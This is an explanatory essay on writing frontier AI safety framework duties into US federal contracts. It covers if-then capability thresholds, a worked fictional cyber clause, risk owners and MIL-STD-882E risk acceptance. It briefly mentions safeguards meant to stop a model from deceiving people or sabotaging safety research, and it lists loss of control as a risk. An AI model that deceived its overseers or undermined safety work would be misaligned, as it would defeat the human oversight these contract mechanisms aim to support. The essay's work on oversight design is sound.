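# Writing frontier AI safety framework duties into federal contracts as checkable deliverables

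## Safety frameworks, federal contracts and what a contracting officer can check

A frontier safety framework is a document that sets out how an AI developer tests its most capable models for severe risks and what it does about the results. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI all have one. The developer writes the document, interprets it and can rewrite it. US federal agencies buy AI from some of these companies, and the government can enforce a purchase contract, unlike a company policy. Some advocates therefore want agencies to use their contracts to hold developers to safety duties. Whether that would work depends largely on how the duties are worded, because the official who decides whether the company met them did not build the model and may know little about AI.

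### What a framework contains

A framework starts with risk domains, the broad kinds of harm that the developer tests for. The usual domains are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and help with cyberattacks. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal for a federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would add explosives, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and loss of control over a model.

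Within each domain the developer sets thresholds. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which the developer agrees that a risk calls for a response, such as the point where a model could give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. Evaluations test whether a model has reached a threshold. They range from exam-style question sets to red-teaming, in which experts try to draw dangerous behavior out of the model. The results are often inconclusive. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several companies that released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A contract that required a response only once the capability was proven would not have obliged those companies to add the safeguards.

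Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a model. Some protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) from theft. Others limit misuse by customers, through filters, monitoring or restricted access. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) want developers to pair each capability threshold with a matching standard for safeguards. If a model scores above a stated level on a test, the developer must bring its safeguards up to a stated strength, or pause development or deployment until it can. People in the field call this an if-then commitment. The last part of a framework is governance, which covers who makes these decisions, who checks them and who can stop a release.

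Real frameworks fall well short of this pattern. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would reach 54%, so the low scores are not simply the result of an impossible standard. The scores are limited evidence of conduct, since the study covered what companies wrote, and companies may do more or less than that. But the wording matters to a contract drafter who borrows from a framework, because much of it leaves the developer free to decide what to do. Most of the twelve companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major steps like pausing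 development.

### Who has to publish one

Anthropic and OpenAI published early versions of their safety frameworks in 2023. The practice spread more widely after the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where a larger group of companies signed voluntary commitments to publish one. Twelve developers had a framework by the time Stelling and colleagues scored them.

Legislators have since turned part of this practice into law. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, which must also cover models they deploy only internally. A developer that violates its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 bring the number of state framework statutes to three, and Americans for Responsible Innovation gives the same count. In the European Union, the AI Act puts legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models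 pose systemic risks. A company can show that it complies by signing the Code of Practice, which requires signatories to supply a framework to the EU's AI Office, or in principle by some other means.

Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation under SB 53, and Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the state statutes do not guarantee an adequate framework. A large developer will probably already have a framework on file, so a federal agency need not ask for a new one. The harder work is choosing which of the framework's promises should bind the developer and defining in the contract what would count as breaking them.

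### How a federal contract works

Federal agencies buy under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which the government has been rewriting since 2025. Agencies already use the new text through "class deviations", which are authorized departures from the codified rules, but the formal rulemaking is unfinished. *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026), a running guide from the law firm Wiley Rein, lists proposed rules for 20 parts of the FAR on June 23, 2026 and for 16 more on September 18. A final set had yet to appear at the start of December. Some of the proposals go further than the deviation text, so anyone drafting a clause now should expect the details to change.

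The contracting officer is the government official with authority to sign, change, enforce and end a contract. A contracting officer's representative, usually someone from the office that needs the product, follows the technical work and reports on it. By long-standing practice, the representative cannot change the contract's terms. Older guides cite outdated section numbers for both roles. According to a comparison of the old and new text by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the contracting officer's responsibilities moved from FAR 1.602-2 to 1.402-2, and the section on the representative moved from 1.604 to 1.404.

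A purchase usually begins with a solicitation, in which the agency describes what it wants, the terms it requires and how it will choose among offers. At award, the contracting officer signs a contract with the chosen company, and the terms become binding. The company must then provide deliverables, which are items, documents or completed actions that it has to hand over or show by a stated date. In a contract for an AI model, access to the model would be one deliverable, and a report of its evaluation results could be another.

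Under Part 46 of the *FAR Overhaul* text, which governs quality, the office responsible for the technical requirements prescribes the inspections and tests, and the contracting officer must put appropriate quality requirements into both the solicitation and the contract. While writing the statement of work, the agency should also prepare a surveillance plan that lists the work it will watch and how. These steps come early, so if nobody thought about safety evaluations before the solicitation went out, the agency will probably have to bargain for them afterwards.

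Acceptance is the government's formal acknowledgment that a deliverable conforms to the contract. The contracting officer is responsible for it unless the agency assigns it elsewhere. An acceptance criterion is the test a deliverable has to pass. When a deliverable fails, the officer ordinarily gives the company a chance to correct it within the delivery schedule, normally at no extra cost to the government, and otherwise should reject it. The officer may accept a flawed item for reasons such as urgency, but needs the technical office's agreement first and, if the flaw is serious, must obtain a price reduction or something else of value in return. A rejection notice must be prompt and include reasons. If the officer waits too long, the item may in some cases count as accepted by law. Payment normally follows acceptance, so the officer has most of the leverage before accepting.

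Part 46 has a category for complex items, whose qualities are "not wholly visible in the end item" and whose conformance the parties have to establish progressively, through measurements, tests and controls. A frontier AI model fits this category fairly well, because a contracting officer cannot tell from using the model whether the developer ran its biological weapons evaluation.

For commercial services, by contrast, the government must by default rely on the seller to do all the inspection and testing needed before offering the service for acceptance. Agencies often buy AI on commercial terms. Part 46 still forbids any contract that would preclude government inspection, but the default suggests that a framework duty will usually be a record that the developer produces and hands over, which the agency checks instead of running the test itself.

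Part 46's grading of defects is a worse fit. A nonconformance is "critical" if it is likely to endanger people who use, maintain or depend on the item, or to prevent a vital agency mission. A skipped biological weapons evaluation mainly endangers people who have nothing to do with the purchase, and the agency's staff might use the model for years without trouble. A contracting officer could therefore struggle to class the omission as critical, or even as major, unless the drafters had specified its grade in the contract.

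### Observable and verifiable

Economists who study contracts distinguish observable facts from verifiable ones. A fact is observable if the parties to the contract can see it, and verifiable if one of them can prove it to an outsider, such as a court, at reasonable cost.

Suppose a homeowner pays a painter for two coats of paint and watches him apply only one. Six months later, a judge cannot tell from looking at the wall how many coats it received, so it is her word against his. If the contract had required the painter to send a dated photograph after each coat, she still could not prove much about the paint, but she could show the judge that he owed her two photographs and sent only one.

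Promises in a safety framework can be hard to enforce without records. An agency engineer and the developer's own staff might both watch a model cross a threshold during a test session. But if the developer didn't owe the agency a signed log of the session, the contracting officer may have little evidence to put before a board of contract appeals, one of the tribunals that hear disputes between agencies and contractors. A drafter who wants an enforceable duty therefore has good reason to ask for records, although records can be complete even when the test was poor.

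### Where matters stand in December 2026

The General Services Administration's new AI clause, in effect since October 19, 2026, is about protecting government data in systems built on large language models, according to Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). A general web search for a federal contract or solicitation that requires a frontier safety framework turns up coverage of that clause but no such requirement. This is weak evidence that none exists, because agencies post solicitations on a separate government site, SAM.gov, and terms for classified work need not be public. In May 2026, for example, the Defense Department announced agreements with eight frontier AI companies for its classified networks, according to GovWin's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* (2026).

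Federal review of frontier models happens mainly through a separate process, under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told several agencies to build, within 60 days, a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which a developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. This framework is a government review scheme, unrelated to a developer's own safety framework. Section 3 says it does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance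 of new models.

The review is narrow because a cyber benchmark does not cover biological weapons or loss of control. It may also miss models it should catch. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too tight or if the review period is too short. Few people can judge how the scheme works, because the White House planned to show the details only to participating companies, as Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The scheme was finished in August but still unpublished on October 13, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) described it as a de facto licensing system.

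Like Conner, Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) questions the word "voluntary", and the Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. However the review works in practice, the order itself gives a contracting officer little to check. It does not require vendors to enter the review, and a classified threshold would be an awkward acceptance criterion in an unclassified contract because neither the bidders nor the public could read it. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that developers have made further voluntary promises under the White House Accord, including to hire outside auditors by December 31.

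Some proposals would tie procurement to safety. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) asks the administration to make federal contracts conditional on a completed pre-deployment evaluation and approval for release. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework includes a "procurement gate". The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that this gate relies on evaluation methods and deliverables that nobody has yet developed.

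There are three positions on framework duties in federal contracts. Supporters of checkable duties want the contract to specify in advance which test result triggers a response, what that response is and what proof the developer must hand over. Supporters of process duties would require the developer to maintain a framework, follow its procedures and disclose the results, but would let it decide at the time how to respond. Opponents would keep such duties out of federal contracts.

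## The case for checkable duties, and how an if-then commitment becomes a contract term

Supporters of checkable duties want the contract to contain an if-then commitment, which requires a particular response if an AI model reaches a particular capability. Holden Karnofsky explained the idea in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. He had helped develop it in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and he credits the term to another paper. Karnofsky calls the capability that triggers the response a "tripwire".

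Karnofsky's main example concerns weapons of mass destruction. The tripwire is the ability to advise a malicious amateur so well that he has a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. In the notes, Karnofsky suggests that the amateur might have perhaps $50,000 and six months, and that the chance of success would be above 10%. A developer whose model has this ability may deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that can't meet those conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

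If-then commitments appeal partly because people who disagree about AI can accept the same one. Someone who expects the triggering capability next year expects safeguards then, while someone who thinks it will never arrive expects to pay only for some tests.

Karnofsky, who was not writing about procurement, expected voluntary commitments to come first, then industry standards and outside audits, and then regulation, perhaps after about two years. In 2024 he thought it was probably too early for governments to prescribe specific commitments. He has since changed his view of the approach, which is relevant to the case for process duties. Two years have now passed, but in February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that outside assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks were still limited, partly because no standardized external audits existed. A contract can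 make a commitment binding without waiting for general regulation, because it binds only a developer that chooses to sign.

### Why fix the terms before award

Before award, neither side knows how the model or its successor will score. The developer wants the contract and has little reason to fight over the exact meaning of a threshold it may never reach. After a bad result, each possible reading of the term has consequences for both sides. The company has a release date, and its staff may sincerely believe the model is safe. The agency may have built its work around the product and want a lenient reading too.

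*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about developers' internal decisions. It recommends that companies set their thresholds while planning a model, before the final training run, partly because early safety work is less exposed to the pressure of a release deadline. But a company can still revise these thresholds on its own unless they are written into a contract, which it needs the government's agreement to change.

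A dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, shows what can happen without that constraint. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required extra safeguards at that level, against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. As Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026), OpenAI answered that the group had misread the framework, though it also called its own wording "ambiguous". The safety report released with the model had included OpenAI's reading, that the safeguards were needed only if a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the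 ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, but relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgment because it had no definitive way to measure it.

OpenAI may well have described its original intention accurately, but an outsider has no good way to verify that, and OpenAI issued the clarification in its own favor at the moment of release. If a contract had contained the same duty with a named test and a score, the text would have shown whether the autonomy condition was included. OpenAI could still have argued for the condition before award, and the agency could have asked how anyone would measure it.

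Fixed terms also hold bidders to the same standard, which an agency would not achieve by requiring each bidder to follow its own framework. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared three developers' cyber thresholds and found that they differ in kind. OpenAI's "high" threshold depends on what the model can do, such as automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's depends on the consequences, and is met when a model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". One model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. The February 2026 version of Anthropic's framework had no cyber threshold at all. Anthropic continued to test for cyber capabilities, but the framework did not commit it to apply safeguards in response to the results.

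Three bidders with equally capable models could then owe the agency three different things, and the bidder with the loosest framework might be able to offer the lowest price. Anterola and colleagues worry about this kind of race to the bottom across the industry. They propose a common minimum threshold and a shared way of measuring it, which leaves each company free to be stricter. An agency can do the same for a single purchase by putting one test and one trigger value into the solicitation. Bidders can then work out what the duty might cost them, and any bidder that thinks the test is unfair can object while the agency can still change it for everyone.

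The argument that matters most to a contracting officer is that checkable duties make it easier to prove whether a company has complied. Companies often rely on proprietary tests, as Anterola and colleagues point out, so outsiders have trouble verifying whether a model has crossed a threshold. A signed test report with a due date solves part of this problem, because the officer can establish that the report is late without a theory of AI risk.

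Checkable duties also help developers. Karnofsky observes in the Carnegie Endowment primer that a company with a clear commitment can forecast when its models will reach the tripwire and hire people to build the safeguards in time. A company that knows which four safeguards a certain score will require can start on them before anyone runs the test. Under a vaguer duty, it would have to guess what the agency will later consider appropriate.

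### A gate at award

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a simpler condition in a letter to President Trump on May 11, 2026. A developer would have to complete an evaluation and receive approval before it could hold federal contracts. The National Institute of Standards and Technology and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the government, would develop the evaluation methods.

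The review would apply to large developers, whichever model they sell. A company would qualify if it had spent at least $100 million on computing power for frontier training in the previous 12 months, or earned at least $500 million a year from AI. Affiliates would be counted together, so a company could not avoid the review by splitting itself up. The letter's reason for targeting companies is that a system's abilities now come partly from the software and computing power around the model, so a definition based on the model alone may soon be out of date.

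A contracting officer could check this condition easily, because the approval either exists or does not. But whoever grants the approval would have to make the difficult judgment, and the letter leaves the criteria to methods that NIST and CAISI would still have to write. The letter also does not cover what should happen to a running contract when a later test goes badly. The administration chose a voluntary review the following month, so no such approval requirement exists for now. Even if one did, an if-then term would still be useful to an agency because it can apply after award.

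### Pairing a measured risk with a measured safeguard

Campos and colleagues give the most developed account of how the two halves of the term should fit together. A *key risk indicator* is a measurable sign of how dangerous a model might be, such as its score on a set of hacking tasks. A *key control indicator* is a measurable sign of how well the safeguards work, such as the share of attempts to bypass them that succeed. Their thresholds are paired, so that when the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must meet its own.

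They illustrate this with an invented example. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a public set of cybersecurity tasks, the developer must maintain level 3 on a published scale for the security of model weights. The aim is to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% per year.

That last figure is the risk tolerance, the amount of risk society is prepared to accept. It is linked to the two thresholds, so that any two of the three determine the third. If the agency wanted to halve the tolerated risk in the example, it would have to require better security at a score of 60%, or accept level 3 only for less capable models. A drafter who picks a score and a safeguard therefore accepts some level of risk, even if no one writes it down.

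The Federal Aviation Administration sets an explicit risk tolerance for aviation, requiring catastrophic failures to be rarer than one per billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues found no AI developer that stated its tolerance explicitly in the way they recommend, and they admit that current methods make it hard to connect a benchmark score to a quantity of harm. An agency drafting a clause today would have to make an educated guess about that link. The pair of thresholds would still be checkable, but the agency shouldn't expect to prove that it had chosen the right pair.

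Measuring the safeguard also keeps a developer from satisfying a promise to "implement monitoring" with very little monitoring. A control indicator sets how much protection the developer must achieve but lets the developer choose the method. The developer can switch to a better filter without amending the contract if the new filter passes the same test. In the Carnegie primer, Karnofsky suggests checking safeguards through red-teaming, with testers certifying them only after trying and failing to get dangerous behavior out of the model.

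According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, the first version of Google DeepMind's framework, published in 2024, listed capability levels and possible mitigations but left the company to decide case by case which mitigations suited which level. Because the framework did not pair them in advance, a model could have reached a level without anyone outside the company knowing what the company then had to do.

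### Building the term part by part

Consider a fictional purchase. A federal agency buys access to a model that the developer hosts on its own servers. One function lets the model run commands and use network tools by itself. The agency is worried that the model, or whatever replaces it, will become good at breaking into computer networks. The first draft of the contract contains this promise:

> The contractor will monitor its models for significant cyber capabilities and, where appropriate, take timely and proportionate steps to reduce the risk.

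A conscientious company might keep this promise well, but the contracting officer would struggle to show that another company had broken it, because almost every word requires a judgment that the developer is better placed to make. The agency has to replace the wording piece by piece.

The new draft first replaces "its models", which is too loose for a hosted service because the developer could test one version and serve another without the agency installing anything. The draft identifies the model by its version number and also covers any successor, meaning any model the developer puts in its place in the agency's service. It also requires the tests to use the same tools that agency staff have, because a model could do badly when tested without them and much better in the product.

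"Significant cyber capabilities" leaves a lot of room for interpretation, as do framework phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance," which Karnofsky criticized for this in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024). The agency therefore names Test Set A, version 1.0, which consists of 100 network-attack tasks, each with an automatic check for success. It specifies the version because swapping ten hard tasks for ten easy ones would change the score without any change in the model. The set is also held out, meaning that the developer has not seen the tasks and nobody has published them. Otherwise, a model could score well by memorizing answers from its training data, which would trigger the safeguards unnecessarily. Numerical triggers have some precedent. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, xAI and a smaller developer, Magic, both based thresholds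 in their frameworks on benchmark scores. xAI used public benchmarks, which outsiders can rerun more easily but which are also more likely to leak into training data.

Since the developer may not see the tasks, somebody else has to run them. A developer that would rather not meet the trigger also has an incentive to put little effort into testing, because even a capable model will then score low. Campos and colleagues want testers to work as hard at drawing out a model's abilities as real attackers would, including by giving it more computing power during the test. The agency therefore specifies the number of attempts per task and the computing budget, and names an independent laboratory to run the tests.

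The laboratory shouldn't also decide what counts as a dangerous score. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan Liu criticizes the federal review of frontier models because the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside check on errors. She proposes using federally funded research centers as assessors. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Such a center could fill the laboratory's role here, although the extra step would take time and money.

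Drafters can easily forget the testing schedule, and that omission may do the most damage. A developer that promises to act when a test shows a capability, but not to run the test, can keep its promise by never testing. Campos and colleagues would tie the frequency of testing both to growth in the computing power used for training and to the calendar, because better prompts and tools can make a model more capable after training ends. The agency can't see how much computing power the developer uses, so it relies on dates and events. The laboratory tests the model before agency staff first use it, before any successor goes into service, and every six months. The developer must deliver the laboratory's report each time, even when the score is low. If it had to report only high scores, the contracting officer could not tell whether a missing report meant a low score or no test.

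Then there is the trigger value, which the example sets at 50 of the 100 tasks. Without a number, the parties would have to argue about whether a score was "significant" after they had seen it. Anterola and colleagues propose a way to reason about where such a number should go. For each type of attack, they estimate the expected yearly harm as

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

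and compare the result with and without AI. To take made-up figures, suppose that criminals attempt 1,000 attacks a year, succeed in 5% of them and cause $1 million of harm each time. The expected harm is $50 million. If a model raised the attempts to 1,200 and the success rate to 6%, the figure would be $72 million, so the model would have added $22 million a year. Drafters could choose the score at which they expect the added harm to become unacceptable.

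Test scores are hard to convert into those inputs. An attack usually requires several steps in a row to succeed, so the chances multiply. A model with an 80% chance at each of five steps completes the whole attack only about a third of the time. Success on separate tasks can therefore make a model look more dangerous than it is. Anterola and colleagues consider a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network the best public stand-in for this kind of ability, but warn that it does not directly measure success in real crime. They describe their own inputs as illustrative. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to support any number, which is one reason to try this kind of clause on cyber capabilities first.

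The trigger should also come early. Stelling and colleagues recommend a safety margin because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, and Karnofsky makes a similar case for a buffer. The cyber tripwires in his *Sketch* are far more demanding than Test Set A. One is the ability to bring a moderately resourced state's hacking program up to the level of the top intelligence services. A score of 50 would not show that a model could do this. It is a warning, set low enough to leave time for a response. (Random error in the score is a separate problem, which matters most when the result is close to 50.)

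A trigger can be too early, however. If the model on offer already scores 70, the condition adds nothing, and the agency should require the safeguards from the first day. It should do the same for safeguards that are easy to adopt. Karnofsky reserves if-then commitments for measures that are burdensome or need long preparation, since a developer can adopt the easy ones as soon as a risk looks at all plausible.

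For the response, the agency replaces "proportionate steps" with four safeguards:

- The developer verifies the identity of every person who uses the function.
- A filter blocks at least 95% of the attack requests in a second fixed set, Test Set B, and the laboratory confirms the result.
- A human reviewer looks at every session that the monitoring system flags, within 24 hours.
- Two employees must approve any access to the model's weights.

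The second safeguard is what Campos and colleagues call a control indicator, because it has its own measured level. The others are actions that leave records. If the contract did not list the safeguards, the developer could respond to the trigger by holding a meeting, and the contracting officer would have to argue that the meeting was not enough.

The safeguards must be in place before wider access, meaning access for any agency employee who could not use the function when the result came in. Anterola and colleagues give a reason to focus on this moment. In their model, the harm a capability enables depends partly on who can reach it, so they multiply it by a factor that is 1 for public access and lower for restricted access. The agency could try to extend the limit to the developer's other customers, which would do more for public safety, but it cannot see their accounts, and the developer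 would probably resist letting one buyer control its sales. The example therefore covers only the agency's service.

"Timely" becomes two deadlines. The developer must notify the contracting officer within two business days and have the safeguards in place within 30 days. Both periods run from the date on the laboratory's report. If they ran from the day the developer determined that the model had met the trigger, the developer could gain time by delaying that determination. The General Services Administration's new AI clause also sets a short notice period, giving contractors 72 hours to tell the contracting officer about a material violation, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

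The contract also has to specify what proves that the safeguards are in place. If the developer only sent an email saying that all four were working, the contracting officer would have to trust it or investigate. So the agency lists one record for each safeguard: the identity-check log, the laboratory's report on the filter, the log of reviewed sessions and the access log for the weights. The safeguards count as in place only once the contracting officer has all four records.

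Finally, the agency has to decide what happens if the response is late. If the contract doesn't specify this, the contracting officer has to choose among general remedies. Ending the whole contract over one late filter would be drastic, and the agency's own staff would probably oppose it. In the example, the developer suspends only the affected function. Developers should be familiar with this principle, since METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of twelve published safety policies, as cited by Anterola and colleagues. Campos and colleagues go further and would have a developer pause development itself until its controls reach the required level. A buyer of a hosted service would have trouble getting that promise and even more trouble checking whether the developer kept it.

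### The finished clause

With every part in place, the fictional clause reads as follows:

> 1. This clause covers the model named in the contract, with the tools supplied to the agency, and any successor.
> 2. The named laboratory runs Test Set A, version 1.0, before agency staff first use the model, before any successor enters service, and every six months. The developer delivers each signed report to the contracting officer within ten business days.
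> 3. If the model solves at least 50 of the 100 tasks, the developer instead delivers the report within two business days of its date, with a notice that the model has met the trigger.
> 4. The developer then gives no more agency users access to the function until the contracting officer has received the listed record for each of the four safeguards.
> 5. If the contracting officer has not received all four records within 30 days of the report's date, the developer suspends the function for all agency users until all four records arrive.

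Suppose a laboratory report dated Monday, March 1, 2027, shows that the model solved 57 tasks. The notice is due on Wednesday, March 3. In mid-March, another office in the agency asks for the function and has to wait. By March 31, the thirtieth day, the developer has delivered three records, but its filter blocks only 91% of the requests in Test Set B, so the developer must switch the function off. If it raises the filter's block rate to 96% and delivers the laboratory's confirmation on April 9, it can switch the function back on.

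If the developer leaves the function on, the contracting officer can show the failure without judging how dangerous the model is. She needs the report with its date and score, the three records, and the agency's own login data from April 1.

Under the original promise, she would find it much harder to show a breach from the same events. The developer could argue that 57 was not "significant" because the tasks are easier than real attacks, and it might be right. It could also argue that a filter that blocks 91% of requests is proportionate and that a better one by April 9 is timely. She would probably need experts to testify that a reasonable developer would have done more, and the developer would have its own experts.

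## Risk owners, required documents and acceptance criteria

The fictional clause sets a trigger, a response and deadlines, but it doesn't specify who at the developer has to act or what makes a record good enough. As drafted, it lets the developer open the function to more users once the contracting officer has "received" four records, and a blank log would count as a record. The agency still has to name a person responsible for the risk, describe each document and set a test for accepting it.

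### A risk owner who can stop the service

Suppose it is April 1, the filter still blocks only 91% of attack requests, and the developer has not switched the function off. The contracting officer calls the developer's listed contact, who works in federal sales. He forwards her message to the product team, which thinks the next version of the filter will pass and asks the legal department whether the contract requires a suspension. Nobody has refused to comply, but a week later the function is still on.

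A risk owner is a named person or position responsible for a stated risk, with the authority to act on it. If the contract had named one, the officer could have called someone able to switch the function off that afternoon.

Americans for Responsible Innovation would require each developer to name an officer responsible for maintaining and implementing its framework. That is useful, but an officer can keep a framework up to date without the power to stop a release. The contract should therefore state that the officer has this power. The drafter probably can't copy the wording from a developer, because few frameworks provide for a dedicated risk officer.

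Military contracts are a better model. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), or MIL-STD-882E, covers hazards in military equipment from design to disposal. It lets a program order a safety plan from the contractor. In that plan, the contractor must identify the responsibility and authority of each person who carries out a safety requirement, summarize the qualifications of its key safety staff, and explain how and when it will notify the government before replacing them.

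For the fictional purchase, the agency could add these paragraphs:

> 6. Before agency staff first use the model, the developer names a risk owner and a deputy, and delivers a delegation signed by its chief executive. The delegation lets either person suspend the function for agency users without anyone else's approval.
> 7. The developer notifies the contracting officer at least ten business days before it replaces either person. If one leaves unexpectedly, the developer names a successor within two business days.
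> 8. If anyone at the developer blocks or reverses a suspension, the developer notifies the contracting officer within one business day.

The clause includes a deputy because the risk owner may be away when the two-day deadline applies. It includes paragraph 8 because a chief executive can overrule almost anyone in the company. The contract can't prevent that, but it can keep the company from hiding it. The agency should also ask for a risk owner outside the team that sells or ships the model, because someone whose bonus depends on the launch date has a financial reason not to delay the launch.

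A risk owner's delegated authority may exist only on paper, so the agency could ask for a drill. Before the first use, the risk owner switches the function off for an hour, and the agency checks its own login data to see whether the shutdown worked. If the risk owner later fails to act, the company is in breach, because the contract binds the company, not its employee.

### Who accepts the risk that remains

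Even when all four safeguards work, some risk remains. Under MIL-STD-882E, the contractor finds the hazards, estimates the risks and proposes measures, but a government official decides whether to accept the residual risk. The more serious that risk, the more senior the official must be.

The estimate combines severity and probability. A hazard is catastrophic if it could cause a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. It is critical if the loss could reach $1 million, marginal at $100,000 and negligible below that, with matching grades of injury and environmental damage. Probability runs from "frequent" to "improbable", which generally means less than one in a million. The Department of Defense standard turns each combination into a risk level:

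| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

An official with authority to accept that level of risk must do so before the program exposes people, equipment or the environment to it. According to a conference briefing on the standard, *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), the program manager can accept low and medium risks, an official at the program executive officer level must accept serious ones, and the acquisition executive of the military department or agency must accept high ones. A representative of the equipment's users must also agree to serious and high risks. Each acceptance applies only to a specific configuration of the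 system. The current edition, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), leaves the choice of officials to the department's applicable instructions, so a drafter should look up the titles in those instructions.

An agency needs to change the scale before using it for frontier AI. The top category starts at one death or $10 million in losses, so a fatal accident on a test range and a cyberattack that costs $500 million would fall in the same category. The standard allows programs to tailor the categories with formal approval, and a drafter should add at least one above "catastrophic".

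Probability is harder to set for software. According to the standard, the chance of a software function failing is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot come from historical data. The standard therefore replaces probability with the software's degree of control. Software that acts on hazardous equipment with no chance for anyone to intervene needs the most scrutiny, while software that only informs an operator needs less. For the most dangerous combinations of severity and control, the program must analyze the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. Nobody can review an AI model's learned weights the way an engineer reviews code, so an agency buying a model would have to rely more on the tests.

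The agency in the example can tie acceptance to facts that the contract already produces, so it doesn't have to estimate a probability. If the model scores below 50, the program manager accepts the risk. If it scores 50 or more and all four safeguards are in place, the agency's chief AI officer must accept the risk in writing, and its chief information security officer must agree. If a safeguard is missing after 30 days, no one can accept the risk informally, and the agency would need a signed change to the contract to keep the function on. Every acceptance lapses when the developer replaces the model.

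Civilian agencies already do something similar. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) requires contracting officers to get the chief AI officer's written agreement before awarding a contract for high-impact AI. Lawyers and cybersecurity staff must also review the purchase. But these officials all work for the agency. If the model helped someone break into a hospital's network, nobody involved in approving the purchase would have represented the hospital. The military's user representative wouldn't fill that gap either, because the role represents the people who operate and maintain the equipment.

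MIL-STD-882E has another rule worth borrowing, which is that missing safety work counts as risk. If a program skips the analysis for its most critical software, it must record the software's contribution to risk as high. The program manager then has to pay for the work or prepare a formal case for accepting a high risk. In the fictional clause, the equivalent would be:

> 9. If the contracting officer has not received a laboratory report by its due date, paragraphs 4 and 5 apply as if the model had met the trigger on that date.

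Without this paragraph, a developer that expected a bad score could gain by delaying the test. The paragraph would need an exception for delays that are the laboratory's fault.

### Ordering the documents

A defense contract orders each document through a separate entry on the Contract Data Requirements List, DD Form 1423. The entry gives the document's title, how often it is due, the date of the first submission, who receives it and whether the government must approve it. It normally also cites a data item description, which is a standard specification of the document's content and format. Different contracts can use the same description, with the list setting the dates and approvals for each purchase.

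Together, they save the government from arguing about what a safety report usually contains. If the description requires a list of excluded tests and the report omits that list, the report is incomplete. The Department of Defense standard lists 17 descriptions that may suit a safety program, including those for safety assessment reports and for reports on the safety of engineering changes.

A contract that cites the standard can also require less than its drafter expects, because a program has to call out each optional task by number. If the contract cites no tasks, the contractor has to meet only the general requirements. These don't include the safety plan that identifies key staff, which is an optional task. An agency that wrote "the developer will comply with its frontier safety framework" could have the same problem, because the framework may not call for the developer to send the agency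 anything.

Civilian agencies can put the same information in a table in the statement of work. The agency in the fictional purchase needs at least five kinds of document.

The developer submits a dated copy of its framework with its offer. The agency also asks for an index showing where the framework covers each duty in the contract, as MIL-STD-882E requires for contractors' safety plans. If the index lists no section for a duty, the agency learns before award that the developer has no procedure for carrying it out.

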